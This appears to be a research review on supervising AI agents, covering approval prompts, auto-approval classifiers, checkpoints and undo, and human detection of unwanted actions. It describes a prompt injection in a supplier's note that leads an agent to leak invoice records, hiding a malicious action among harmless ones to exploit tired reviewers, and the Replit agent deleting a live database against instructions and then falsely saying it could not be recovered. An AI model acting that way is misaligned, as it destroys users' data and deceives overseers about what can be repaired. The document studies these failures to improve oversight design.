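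Approval makes an action safe only if the harness pauses the right actions, the prompt states the consequence, the user reads it, and refusing is easy.

### Choosing which actions to stop for

Most agent actions can be undone. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a model classified only 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents as irreversible. At that rate, users prompted before every action would review roughly 124 reversible actions for each irreversible one.

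The harness can instead stop for approval before certain kinds of action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) uses four: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Rules for deletions and messages would stop both unwanted actions in the folder task. But the harness can apply these rules only if each tool is labeled by what it does. When Yan had a model sort tools by their descriptions and simulated a ban on each kind of action, the bans failed to block 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others.

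It is also unclear which actions count as risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model label 125 coding-agent actions from three reviewers' points of view. The model called 45 of them safe as a cautious reviewer and 87 as a pragmatic one. Agreement among the three was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Turan chose many difficult cases and used no human reviewers, so people might disagree more or less than this.

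Another approach is to ask whether the user authorised the specific action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gives the example of a user who says "cancel my job". The agent finds the job with the most similar name and tries to delete it. The classifier should block this, because the job may belong to someone else. The photo folder is similar, since the user never named it and the agent chose it by comparing file names.

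The classifier works in two stages. A quick first stage blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees and missed 6.6% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. A slower second stage, which rechecked the calls the first had blocked, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the share of missed actions to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

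The agent can also ask questions of its own accord. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Such questions help only if the model detects its own uncertainty, and the agent in the folder task treated matching names as proof.

Some harm comes from a series of actions that each look harmless. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice records into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, so a rule that checks only the current action would allow it.

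### Stating the consequence

Even when the harness stops the right action, the prompt may not help the user judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming users' files. Human review contributed to the harm in 105 of them. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 and an uninformative prompt in 31; some involved both. One such prompt was for the command `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script.

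Hossain and colleagues tested how much a better approval prompt helps. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media, and 20 people used each of four designs. Each person judged 12 proposed actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. The last column is calculated from the published approval counts, with refusing a harmful action as a hit and refusing a harmless one as a false alarm.

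| Design | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 1.3 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 1.4 |
| Details, original instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 1.6 |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 1.8 |

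People refused more actions of both kinds with the more informative designs, but d′ also rose, so they seem to have become better at telling the two kinds apart. Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising the same facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted reduction of 7.9 percentage points had a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

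The consequence statement didn't help with harm that depended on several linked steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such actions with the full log and 7 of 30 with the organised version. The experiment also gave participants a lot of time and showed them many harmful actions. Someone who sees one harmful action in hundreds may not spend 33 seconds on each prompt.

### Whether users read the prompt

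Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's March article and 97% according to its August article. These figures are weaker evidence of careless clicking than they seem, because most prompts are for harmless actions. If one prompt in 200 is for an unwanted action, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of them.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans they see, and suggests that they examine plans more closely. That may be true, but plans are also more likely than routine commands to need changes, and users can reject a plan to ask for changes.

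A controlled test gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The software never ran this command, even if the tester approved it.

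Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The published counts also show how much their decisions overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If each command had needed approval from both the testers and the classifier, they would have stopped 943, six more than the classifier alone, so the testers added very little protection against obvious dangers like these.

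Testers also refused less often as they saw more prompts. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This fits earlier research on security warnings, summarised in *Let the Agent Do It?*, which found that people pay less attention to a warning after seeing it repeatedly, an effect called habituation. However, testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start, so repetition may not explain the whole difference.

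Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, which is a reason to look for independent confirmation. The testers also weren't risking their own code. The article gives no false-alarm rates for this test, so it can't show how well either the testers or the classifier distinguished dangerous commands from harmless ones. The commands were also clearly dangerous, unlike deleting a folder that looks like a duplicate.

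Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is harder to interpret because users chose their own approval mode and a model graded the harm. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work, so manual sessions may have offered more opportunities for serious damage.

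Even users who read prompts carefully may lean towards approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, and an approval prompt always shows the agent's choice first. The two alternatives in the better prompt for the photo folder may reduce this effect, but these studies did not test that.

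### Making refusal easy

The user can allow the photo deletion with one click. If they refuse, they may have to explain what to do with the two folders or wait while the agent tries something else. A prompt that appears while the user is away can also hold up the invoices and the email, which don't depend on the photos.

When auto mode's classifier blocks an action, the harness tells the agent why and instructs it to look for a safer method without trying to get around the block. The harness turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A user's refusal could be handled the same way, so that an agent refused permission to delete a folder would keep it and continue with the rest of the task.

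Refusals can also be mistakes. Participants in Hossain and colleagues' study refused about one in seven harmless actions with the consequence-based design. A wrong refusal does little harm if the agent finds another way, but it may leave an urgent email unsent. None of these studies measured how often people had doubts about an action but approved it because refusing was too much trouble.

### When more prompts reduce safety

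Prompts use up attention even when the user approves them all correctly. Turan models this by assuming that a reviewer catches every dangerous action up to some number of prompts, the reviewer's capacity, and then becomes less reliable. For the prompt in position n and a capacity of C, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)).

In other words, reliability falls by two percentage points with each prompt beyond the capacity, but never below 20%.

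Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, ten of them dangerous, and the reviewer can handle 25 prompts. Software imperfectly ranks the actions by risk and prompts the reviewer to approve the ones ranked riskiest. The dangerous actions are spread evenly among the prompts.

| Prompts (invented example) | Dangerous actions among them | Average reliability | Dangerous actions stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
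| 20 | 5 | 100% | 5.0 |
| 40 | 8 | 94% | 7.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 56% | 5.6 |

The middle option, with between 20 and 100 prompts, stops the largest number of the ten dangerous actions. With 20 prompts, the reviewer is alert but never sees five of them. With 100, the reviewer sees all ten but approves nearly half.

Turan's simulation of the 125 labelled actions showed a similar pattern. With a capacity of 25, the best policy was to ask about 64% of the actions, which let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Asking about every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. These figures are high partly because the software ranked these difficult cases poorly.

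The simulation assumes that people tire in this way, which Turan acknowledges, proposing a study with human reviewers. Anthropic's test suggests that the simulation also greatly overestimates how many dangerous actions alert reviewers catch, since Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands early on. As a rough check, suppose that reviewers catch 17% during the first 50 prompts and 5% afterwards. The three policies in the table would then stop 0.9, 1.4 and 1.1 of the ten dangerous actions. The forty-prompt policy would still be best, but the low starting rate would matter far more than the choice of policy.

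An attacker could exploit tired reviewers by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a policy that asked for approval of 88% of routine actions let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A policy that asked for approval of 26% stopped it every time until there were around 100 harmless actions. The Singapore Consensus reports that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks of this kind.

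### Deciding in advance or interrupting later

Standing rules are one way to reduce the number of prompts. Yan tested them with 113 people who had no professional background in software. Each supervised a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the task. The other seven, such as permanently deleting an old timesheet, went beyond it.

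In one group, users decided whether to allow each action. In the second, a model allowed eight necessary actions and asked the user about the other ten. In the third, users set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of Yan's four kinds of action.

| Measure | Every action | Model decides some | User's own rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Extra actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
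| Timesheet deletions approved when asked | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Average time on decisions, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who set their own rules blocked a smaller share of extra actions than people who decided on every action, by an adjusted 20.1 percentage points (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the extra actions they were asked about. People who would have refused may have been more likely to choose "never" and so have seen fewer prompts. That could have raised the approval rate, but it doesn't explain why the group blocked less overall. Part of the group also joined later, without random assignment.

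Fewer prompts did not lead to better decisions here, contrary to what the capacity model might imply. But even 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

The blocking rates also don't measure exactly how often participants noticed extra actions, because Yan counted an action as extra if the task didn't call for it, even if the participant wanted it. In the group that decided on every action, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and many of them probably understood the request and liked the idea. The 35% approval rate for permanently deleting the timesheet is more worrying, though some of those participants may have wanted it gone too.

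Some experienced users turn off most approval prompts and interrupt the agent when they see a problem. In Anthropic's February study of Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions.

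Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but a higher interruption rate doesn't show that experienced users catch more unwanted actions. Once they turn off the prompts, interrupting is the main way left to object. Of the interruptions Anthropic sampled, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who keep using the tool for 750 sessions may also have worked differently from the start.

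Interrupting works best when a mistake develops over several steps, such as an agent building the wrong feature. Deleting the photo folder takes 0.4 seconds, so even an attentive user would be too late to stop it. Someone who normally approves everything automatically could still keep prompts for deletions and messages to outsiders, which in the folder task would mean two prompts instead of twelve.

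## Checkpoints and undo

Users who turn off approval prompts depend on being able to repair mistakes afterwards, which they can do in three ways. Restoring a checkpoint returns everything it covers to an earlier state. Reversing a single action undoes only the changes that action made. Compensation makes up for an irreversible action with a new one, such as sending a correction after a wrong email.

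The table shows how someone could repair each change in the folder task.

| Action | Repair | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3. Created "Archive" | Delete the folder | It now has files in it |
| 4. Moved 31 drafts | Move them back | Links that colleagues have since updated break again |
| 5. Deleted "Site photos (2)" | Restore the drive's copy | The copy expires after thirty days |
| 6. Renamed four files | Change the names back | Another file may now have one of the old names |
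| 9. Entered six amounts | Clear the six cells | A colleague may have corrected an amount since |
| 11. Wrote a draft | Delete the draft | Very little |
| 12. Sent the summary | Send a correction | Nine people already have the first email |

It is also safest to undo the latest action first and work backwards, because anyone who deletes "Archive" before moving the drafts back will delete the drafts with it.

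### Linear and selective undo

A checkpoint usually contains a snapshot, a record of how some files or a database looked at one moment. Software can often make one without copying everything. For example, Neon, which supplies databases to the app-building service Replit, can mark a moment in a database's history and open a working branch from it. Version control also stores snapshots, but developers usually save those themselves and keep them permanently, whereas a coding agent's harness saves checkpoints automatically and deletes old ones.

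Linear undo reverses actions one at a time and can't skip any. Recovering the photos this way would also mean losing the new file names, the invoice amounts and the draft, and the undo would stop at the first step because the email can't be unsent. Restoring a checkpoint has a similar drawback. In an example from Anthropic, one prompt has the agent reorganise a file and the next has it add tests. The user can go back to the second prompt, which removes the tests and keeps the reorganised file, but can't use a checkpoint to remove the reorganisation and keep the tests.

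Selective undo reverses one action without changing later ones. This is easy in the folder task because the drive has a copy of the photos and the invoice amounts don't depend on them.

Undoing an action becomes hard when a later action used its result. Suppose the budget also has a cell for the cost of printing every site photo at 3 euros each. The two folders held 92 photos, but the agent counts them after the deletion, finds 46 and enters 138 euros. Restoring the folder brings back the photos but leaves the cell at 138, although it should now be 276. Clearing the cell would also be wrong, so someone has to recalculate it. The summary that went to nine people still has the old total.

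To warn the user about the cell, the software has to detect that the cell depends on the deletion. The harness can record which files each action read and changed, but the agent may count the pictures at one step and use the number several steps later. Only the model's prompt connects those two steps, so the file records may not show the dependency. The software could treat every later action as dependent to avoid missing any, but then selective undo would be no better than linear undo.

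### Sagas

Database researchers faced this problem long before AI agents. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* calls a transaction externalized once another transaction has read its changes. Cancelling an externalized transaction properly could mean cancelling everything that relied on it, and compensation is a way to avoid those further cancellations.

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, worked out how to organise compensation for long tasks. Their example is a customer who books several flights and pauses to think after each one. If the database treated all the bookings as one transaction, it would typically lock the flights until the customer had finished, and everyone else would have to wait. A saga splits the task into smaller transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, that take effect one by one. Each has a compensating transaction, C, that cancels it, though the last may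 not need one. The system guarantees that it will run either

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or, if the task fails after step j,

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

So the customer ends up with all the flights or none of them.

A compensating transaction undoes the saga's own change without restoring the old state. Suppose a flight has 40 bookings and the saga adds one, making 41. Other customers then add three more, making 44. If the saga fails, resetting the count to 40 would erase the other customers' bookings, so the compensating transaction subtracts one, leaving 43. Likewise, if colleagues have edited the budget spreadsheet during an agent's run, the harness should undo only the agent's edits.

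A saga also provides less protection, because other people can see and act on its half-finished results. Compensation may cost money too. Enterprise Integration Patterns, a website on software design, gives the example of airlines that charge a cancellation fee. In *Consistency and Correctness in Data-Oriented Workflow Systems*, Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues observe that many developers can write and test a saga, but few make it handle server crashes correctly. After a crash, the software needs a record of which steps it had finished and must make sure that the compensation still runs.

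The email in the folder task shows how little compensation can achieve. The user can ask the two outsiders to delete the summary and can send a copy to the team member the agent left out. But the email is on mail servers the user doesn't control, and the outsiders may have read it. Restoring the user's mailbox to an earlier state would only remove the copy in the "Sent" folder, leaving the user with less evidence of the mistake while the recipients still had the email.

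### What coding agents save

Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each prompt from the user, according to Anthropic. It keeps snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and, by default, deletes them about 30 days after the session's last snapshot. The user can restore the files, the conversation or both.

These checkpoints cover changes the agent made with its own editing tools, but not changes made by shell commands or most subagents. If the folder task were a single prompt in Claude Code, there would be one checkpoint, from before action 1. Restoring it would undo every edit it covered, including any the user wanted to keep. If the agent had deleted the photos with a shell command, which is a normal way to delete a folder, they would stay deleted.

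The makers of Cursor, Kiro and Tabnine describe similar features in their documentation, as does Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*.

| Tool | What a checkpoint covers | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Files the agent changed with its editing tools | Shell commands and most subagents |
| Cursor | The agent's changes to the code | The user's own edits |
| Kiro | Files the agent changed | Shell commands and some connected tools |
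| Tabnine | All project files, the conversation and the pending tool call | Anything outside the project |
| Replit | Project files, the conversation and connected databases | The live database needs a separate restore |

Replit keeps separate databases for development and the live app. A checkpoint restores the development database. To restore the live database, users choose a point within the last 7 or 28 days, depending on their plan, according to Replit's documentation.

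Restoring a checkpoint can also destroy good work. If a user edits a file by hand after Kiro has taken its snapshot, going back to that checkpoint erases the edit. The open-source agent Hermes avoids this by default. It restores only files that the agent changed and preserves the user's edits, according to its maker, Nous Research. It also lets the user preview the differences, and it saves the current state first so that the user can reverse the restore. A Cursor user complained in a 2025 forum post, *'Restore Checkpoint' permanently destroys change history*, that reversing a restore no longer worked in Cursor, although Cursor still promised it in the confirmation message.

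Some users can't find the feature. In April 2026, a user of the same forum asked where the checkpoints were in *Cursor 3*. They were still there, but the button appeared only when the user hovered over an earlier message. In another thread, *Restore Checkpoint not an option*, the answer was that sessions running in the cloud don't have the button, because the changes aren't on the user's computer.

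Rewinding the conversation along with the files can lead the agent to repeat an action. If the user goes back to a point before action 12, the agent loses its record of sending the email and may send the summary to all nine people again when the user repeats the request. The harness could prevent this by keeping a list of messages and payments that restores don't erase.

### GoEX

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang et al., 2024) proposes that people should often review an agent's actions after execution instead of before, because a result is usually easier to judge than the code that will produce it. The paper concedes that checking the process may be better for something like an audit report.

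GoEX, a harness built around this idea, offers undo where possible and otherwise limits the damage the agent can do. For files and databases, the developer can choose between two kinds of undo. With versioning, GoEX keeps the old state, using Git for files and an open transaction for databases. This makes undo reliable but slows the system down. With reversal, the model writes a second command that should cancel the first. Other people can keep using the database in the meantime, but the second command may be wrong.

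GoEX therefore tests the pair of commands in an isolated environment. Copying a whole database would take a lot of resources, so the model writes a miniature one for the test, and the user sees the outcome before deciding whether to keep or undo the change. However, a successful test doesn't guarantee that a deletion can be reversed in the real database. The second command has to put the deleted records back, which the model can do in the miniature database because it made up the records, but it may never have seen the real ones.

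For outside services, GoEX looks up the opposite of each action in a table. If the table has no entry, the model suggests one, and GoEX records whether the suggestion worked. Patil and colleagues describe this as allowing the model "to be wrong at most once", but even one failed reversal causes permanent loss if the action deleted the only copy of something. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions it lists.

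Patil and colleagues accept that a sent email can't really be undone, so for email GoEX limits what the agent can access. It searches the user's request for the names of services and gives the agent access only to those. A request to send a Slack message wouldn't give it access to the user's bank account. In the folder task, though, the request mentions email, so the agent could still email the wrong people. A limit on recipients would help more. The paper presents a design and doesn't test it on users.

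### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's agent. He had told it to make no changes without permission, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported. The agent then told him he couldn't get the data back.

That was false. The day after he posted about the deletion, Lemkin wrote that the agent had called a rollback impossible and claimed all versions of the database were gone, but that "the rollback did work" (The Register, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs*, 2025). Fortune reported instead that he recovered the data manually, so the exact method is unclear. A rollback includes database changes, according to what appears to be Replit's own documentation, quoted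 by the technology news site The Stack. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, also said the company had backups, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*.

The false statement could have done as much harm as the deletion. A user who believed it might have started rebuilding the database by hand or let the backups expire. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's account.

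Ordinary software can check whether a backup exists without asking the model. After a deletion, the harness could show the latest saved state and a button to restore it. Replit's response focused more on preventing such deletions. Masad announced automatic separation of development and live databases, improvements to rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

### Regret about actions nobody can take back

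*Assistant or Actor?* offers some evidence on how people feel when an agent does something they can't undo. Twenty computer science students used OpenClaw for five tasks and rated each from 1 to 5. The last column shows how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting.

| Task | Stakes and reversibility, as the researchers classed them | Success | Trust | Ask first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
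| Find a payment deadline | Low, reversible | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Email a professor | Moderate, irreversible | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internships | Moderate, reversible | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan two days | Low, reversible | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check a final assignment | High, irreversible | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview, though many thought the email itself was fine. The researchers call this delegation regret, which is when users regret an action because they hadn't authorised it, even if the agent did it well. One student who had told the agent to send the email still thought it should have stopped for a review first.

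It isn't clear why the students reacted to the email as they did. The assignment check was also classed as irreversible, yet they were as relaxed about it as about the two-day schedule, probably because the agent only picked out the right file and let the student decide whether to submit it. The email was also the only action that reached another person, and it had the lowest rating for success, so doubts about its quality may explain some of the lost trust. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, which could have affected the ratings too. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate most of these influences.

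In one of the reversible tasks, the agent saved a schedule file while planning the two days, and eight students were surprised to find it. Deleting a file takes a second, but one student complained that the agent hadn't mentioned it. An undo button wouldn't have helped anyone who didn't know the file existed.

### Whether undo can replace prior review

There is a reasonable case for letting agents act first and relying on undo. Most actions are harmless or reversible, so reviewing them all in advance wastes attention. Results can also be easier to judge than proposals, and more people see them. For example, the colleague who used the photos would notice the missing folder but would never see the approval prompt.

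Undo works only if somebody notices the fault in time and every effect is reversible. In the folder task, the agent reports that it has removed duplicates, which gives the user no reason to look for a mistake. A deletion can therefore count as reversible in a log of tool calls but turn out to be permanent.

How much time people have depends on how long the backup lasts. Suppose someone who would miss the photos opens the folder once every thirty days on average, at random times. The chance that this happens within w days of the deletion is

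1 − e^(−w/30).

The chance is 63% with a copy that lasts 30 days. It would be 61% with the 28 days of history on Replit's more expensive plans, and only 21% with the 7 days on the cheaper plan. Keeping backups longer is a cheap way to improve these odds, but data the user wanted to delete also stays around longer.

Even a perfect restore can't reverse what happened in the meantime. If a builder had to revisit the site because the measurements were missing, restoring the photos won't recover the lost day. Similarly, if someone has seen a password, putting it back in a file won't make them forget it.

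People might also check less because they know they can undo mistakes. That would be bad for the email and perhaps acceptable for the renamed files. Patil and colleagues didn't study users, and the student study didn't compare people with and without undo, so neither shows whether this happens. An experiment could give two groups the same planted faults, show only one group an undo button, and count how many faults each group caught before and after the repair deadline.

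For now, the email still needs an approval prompt. If the harness allows the deletion without one, the line it adds to the final report should give the deadline for undoing it, such as "Deleted 'Site photos (2)', 46 pictures; you can restore them until 6 November", with an undo button beside it.

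## How well people catch unwanted actions by computer-use agents

Approval prompts and undo both rely on a person noticing that something is wrong. That can be especially hard with a computer-use agent, because what a click does depends on the rest of the page. If the agent in the folder task worked in an email program's window, its click on "Send" would look the same whether the nine addresses were right or wrong. Agents also visit websites whose owners want visitors to spend or reveal more than they intended.

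### Fewer unwanted actions or better detection

An interface can reduce the harm an agent does by keeping it from attempting unwanted actions, or by helping the user correct more of them. If the agent attempts N unwanted actions and the user corrects a share c, the number left uncorrected is

N × (1 − c).

| Interface (invented) | Unwanted actions attempted | Share corrected | Left uncorrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
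| Plain live view | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Limits what the agent attempts | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Helps the user notice | 40 | 75% | 10 |

Limiting the agent and helping the user notice unwanted actions have the same result here, but limits don't make the user better at noticing them. That matters when the agent does something the limits don't cover.

Chen and colleagues compared four strategies for supervising an agent on the live web in a study with 48 participants. The strategies differed in delegation structure (roughly, how the user and the agent divide the work) and engagement level (roughly, how actively the user takes part). The agent took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but once such an action was visible, plans did not improve people's success at intervening to the same degree. No strategy was best on every subjective measure. The clearest differences were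 in trust, and they depended on the context.

This suggests that plans work more by limiting the agent than by helping the user notice problematic actions. But the weaker result for interventions is harder to interpret, because a strategy that leads to fewer problematic actions also gives people fewer chances to intervene, which makes the estimate of their success less certain.

The remaining unwanted actions may also be harder to spot. Suppose 20 of the 40 unwanted actions are obvious and users correct 80% of them, while the other 20 are subtle and users correct 20%, so they correct half overall. If a plan then prevents 15 of the obvious ones, users correct 8 of the remaining 25, or 32%, even though they are as good at spotting each kind as before. A fair comparison would show people the same unwanted actions under each strategy and separately count how many each one prevents.

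### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* gets closer to this by deliberately putting the problems in its test websites. Dark patterns are designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that shares the visitor's data. The researchers built 16 mock websites for shopping, social media and video, each with one dark pattern, and tested six agents on them. OpenAI's Operator did best, avoiding 11 of the patterns and stopping to ask the user about the other five.

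Next, 22 people each did eight of the tasks themselves and supervised Operator on the other eight. They did not know the study was about manipulation. The table shows how often they avoided each pattern, with averages that weight every pattern equally.

| Dark pattern | Working alone | Supervising Operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Box ticked in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
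| Pressure to disclose personal data | 25% | 50% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Account that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Average of these five, where Operator asked | 33% | 54% |
| Average of the 11 that Operator avoided | 90% | 98% |
| Average of all 16 | 72% | 85% |

According to the paper, people were less likely to fall for the pattern in 14 of the 16 tasks when they supervised the agent. But the published rates show an improvement in ten tasks, a tie at 100% in four and a decline in two. Only 10 to 12 people did each task per condition, so one person can change a rate by eight to ten percentage points. The declines could easily be due to chance, and so could some of the improvements.

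Nearly half of the overall gain came from the 11 patterns that Operator had avoided without a supervisor. People had little to catch in those tasks, so that part of the gain mostly reflects the agent's own caution. The other five patterns, where the agent most needed people's judgement, are a better test of supervision. Avoidance rose there too, but the percentages imply that these five account for 26 of the 28 failures under supervision.

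People can avoid a dark pattern without noticing it. Participants said they had noticed nothing manipulative in 59% of cases when they worked alone and in 66% when they supervised an agent. When supervising, they avoided more patterns but reported fewer, partly because they often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Ending the task protected them from patterns they had not identified.

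Participants may have become more willing to object without getting better at telling good runs from bad ones. The study can't show whether this happened, because every website contained a dark pattern. Someone who rejected every run would have scored close to 100%. Including harmless websites would have shown how often people rejected runs without good reason.

### What supervisors stopped looking at

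The agent's choices also narrowed people's attention. Four participants looked only at the product the agent had selected, and two looked only at the browser tab it had opened. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of trash bags, then went back to the website and realised they might be too small.

Some of this narrowing is harmless. A false claim that a product is nearly sold out does no damage if the agent ignores that product. But people can't recognise a poor choice without seeing the alternatives. In the folder task, a supervisor who watches only the deletion of "Site photos (2)" never sees that the pictures in the two folders differ.

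The split screen added to the problem. Eight participants described switching between the agent's text and its browser, and 13 of the 22 had to guess why the agent had made a choice. One assumed the agent had picked a product because it was the cheapest. Working out the agent's reasons left them with less attention for the page. The researchers propose putting short explanations and warnings on the page so people don't have to look in two places, but they did not test this design.

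### Recordings and live agents

Participants did not supervise a running agent. They watched a recording of Operator, which they could pause. Letting it play counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement. This gave everyone the same run and spared them the wait, but it makes the results less informative about live use in several ways:

- Pausing a video always stops it in time. A live agent may have submitted the form before the user reaches the button.
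- Skipping a recording costs nothing. Someone who stops a real purchase still needs the product.
- Participants could reject a run but could not repair it, for instance by unticking the box and letting the agent continue.
- The recordings used fictional personal data, so participants had less reason to be careful than they would with their own.

The first two probably make supervision look better than it would be in practice, and the last may make it look worse. The avoidance rates therefore show which runs people would object to, but not how many unwanted actions they would correct in time.

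### Reactions to faulty and risky runs

For *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (2026), Cheng, Liang and colleagues had 20 Apple employees supervise what they believed was a live agent. Participants typed requests and watched the mouse move on a real website while a researcher in another room controlled the mouse (the Wizard of Oz method). Half the participants booked a holiday home, and half shopped for Apple products.

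| Kind of run | Holiday home | Shopping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unclear request | Several places are called Springfield | Several products are called Apple TV |
| Normal | Finds a home in San Diego | Finds a yellow iPad |
| Visibly stuck | Searches in a loop for a waterfront home | Searches in a loop for a yellow iPad mini |
| Smooth but wrong | Selects the wrong dates | Selects the wrong warranty option |
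| Risky | Pays for the reservation | Opens a chat with customer service |

Many participants pressed the interrupt button when the agent made a mistake or got stuck, and they usually wanted to give it a new instruction. For example, when the agent could not find the yellow model, one participant wanted to tell it to forget about the colour and move on. A loop is easy to interrupt because it is visible and continues until someone acts, whereas wrong dates appear once, in a form that otherwise looks normal. The study was designed to explore what people want from an agent, so it did not count how many people noticed each kind of fault.

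Participants wanted the agent to ask before doing anything irreversible. One wanted to hear nothing until just before the final click. Another thought people would let an agent pay for a pizza after a few successful orders but would hesitate over larger sums. One participant found the idea of the agent starting a voice call on their behalf "a bit scary".

Participants also expected to watch less carefully in everyday use, because constantly monitoring the agent would save them little time. One said the interrupt button was "definitely not enough" for someone who isn't staring at the screen. They wanted the agent to notify them of errors instead. Notifications would help with the loop if the software detected the repetition, but would help with the wrong dates only if the agent or a separate check compared them with the request.

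These views come from people at one technology company who already knew something about computer-use agents and were talking to a researcher from the same company. They are better evidence of which controls people want than of how well people would use those controls.

### Comparing the stages

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agent research, recommends that tests of human oversight measure detection, the quality of interventions, time, mental effort and recovery. None of the three studies measures every stage between an unwanted action and its correction.

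| Stage | Chen and colleagues | *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* | Cheng and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The problem occurs | Less often with plan-based strategies | The researchers planted one per website | A researcher acted it out |
| The interface shows it | They judged interventions after it became visible | Usually on the page, sometimes disguised | On the page |
| The user notices it | Partly a matter of whether the moment seemed to need judgement | Self-reports after each task | Comments, not counts |
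| The user understands it | Also part of that judgement | Questions and interviews | Comments, not counts |
| The user acts in time | Success of interventions during the run | Skipping a recording | Use of an interrupt button |

The evidence is weakest on whether people notice and understand unwanted actions. A person who lets a run continue may have missed the problem, misjudged it or decided it did not matter, and counting interventions does not distinguish these cases. Researchers could separate them by stopping runs at random moments and asking the person what the agent has just done and whether it is acceptable.

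According to the survey, an agent that asks only after doing something irreversible has notified the user but given them no control. The user can't undo the action, even if they notice the problem every time.

### Risky moments that look routine

Chen and colleagues' qualitative findings suggest that whether people intervened at a risky moment depended partly on whether it seemed to require judgement. The controls they had were not enough by themselves. The other evidence suggests a few reasons why people don't intervene at such moments.

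People seem to recognise a problem most easily when it conflicts with what they set out to do. When participants in the dark patterns study worked alone, 70% noticed and corrected an extra item in the shopping cart, since they had meant to buy only one. A request to create an account doesn't conflict with people's goals in this way, and they often accepted registration as normal. Only a quarter of supervisors avoided the unnecessary account.

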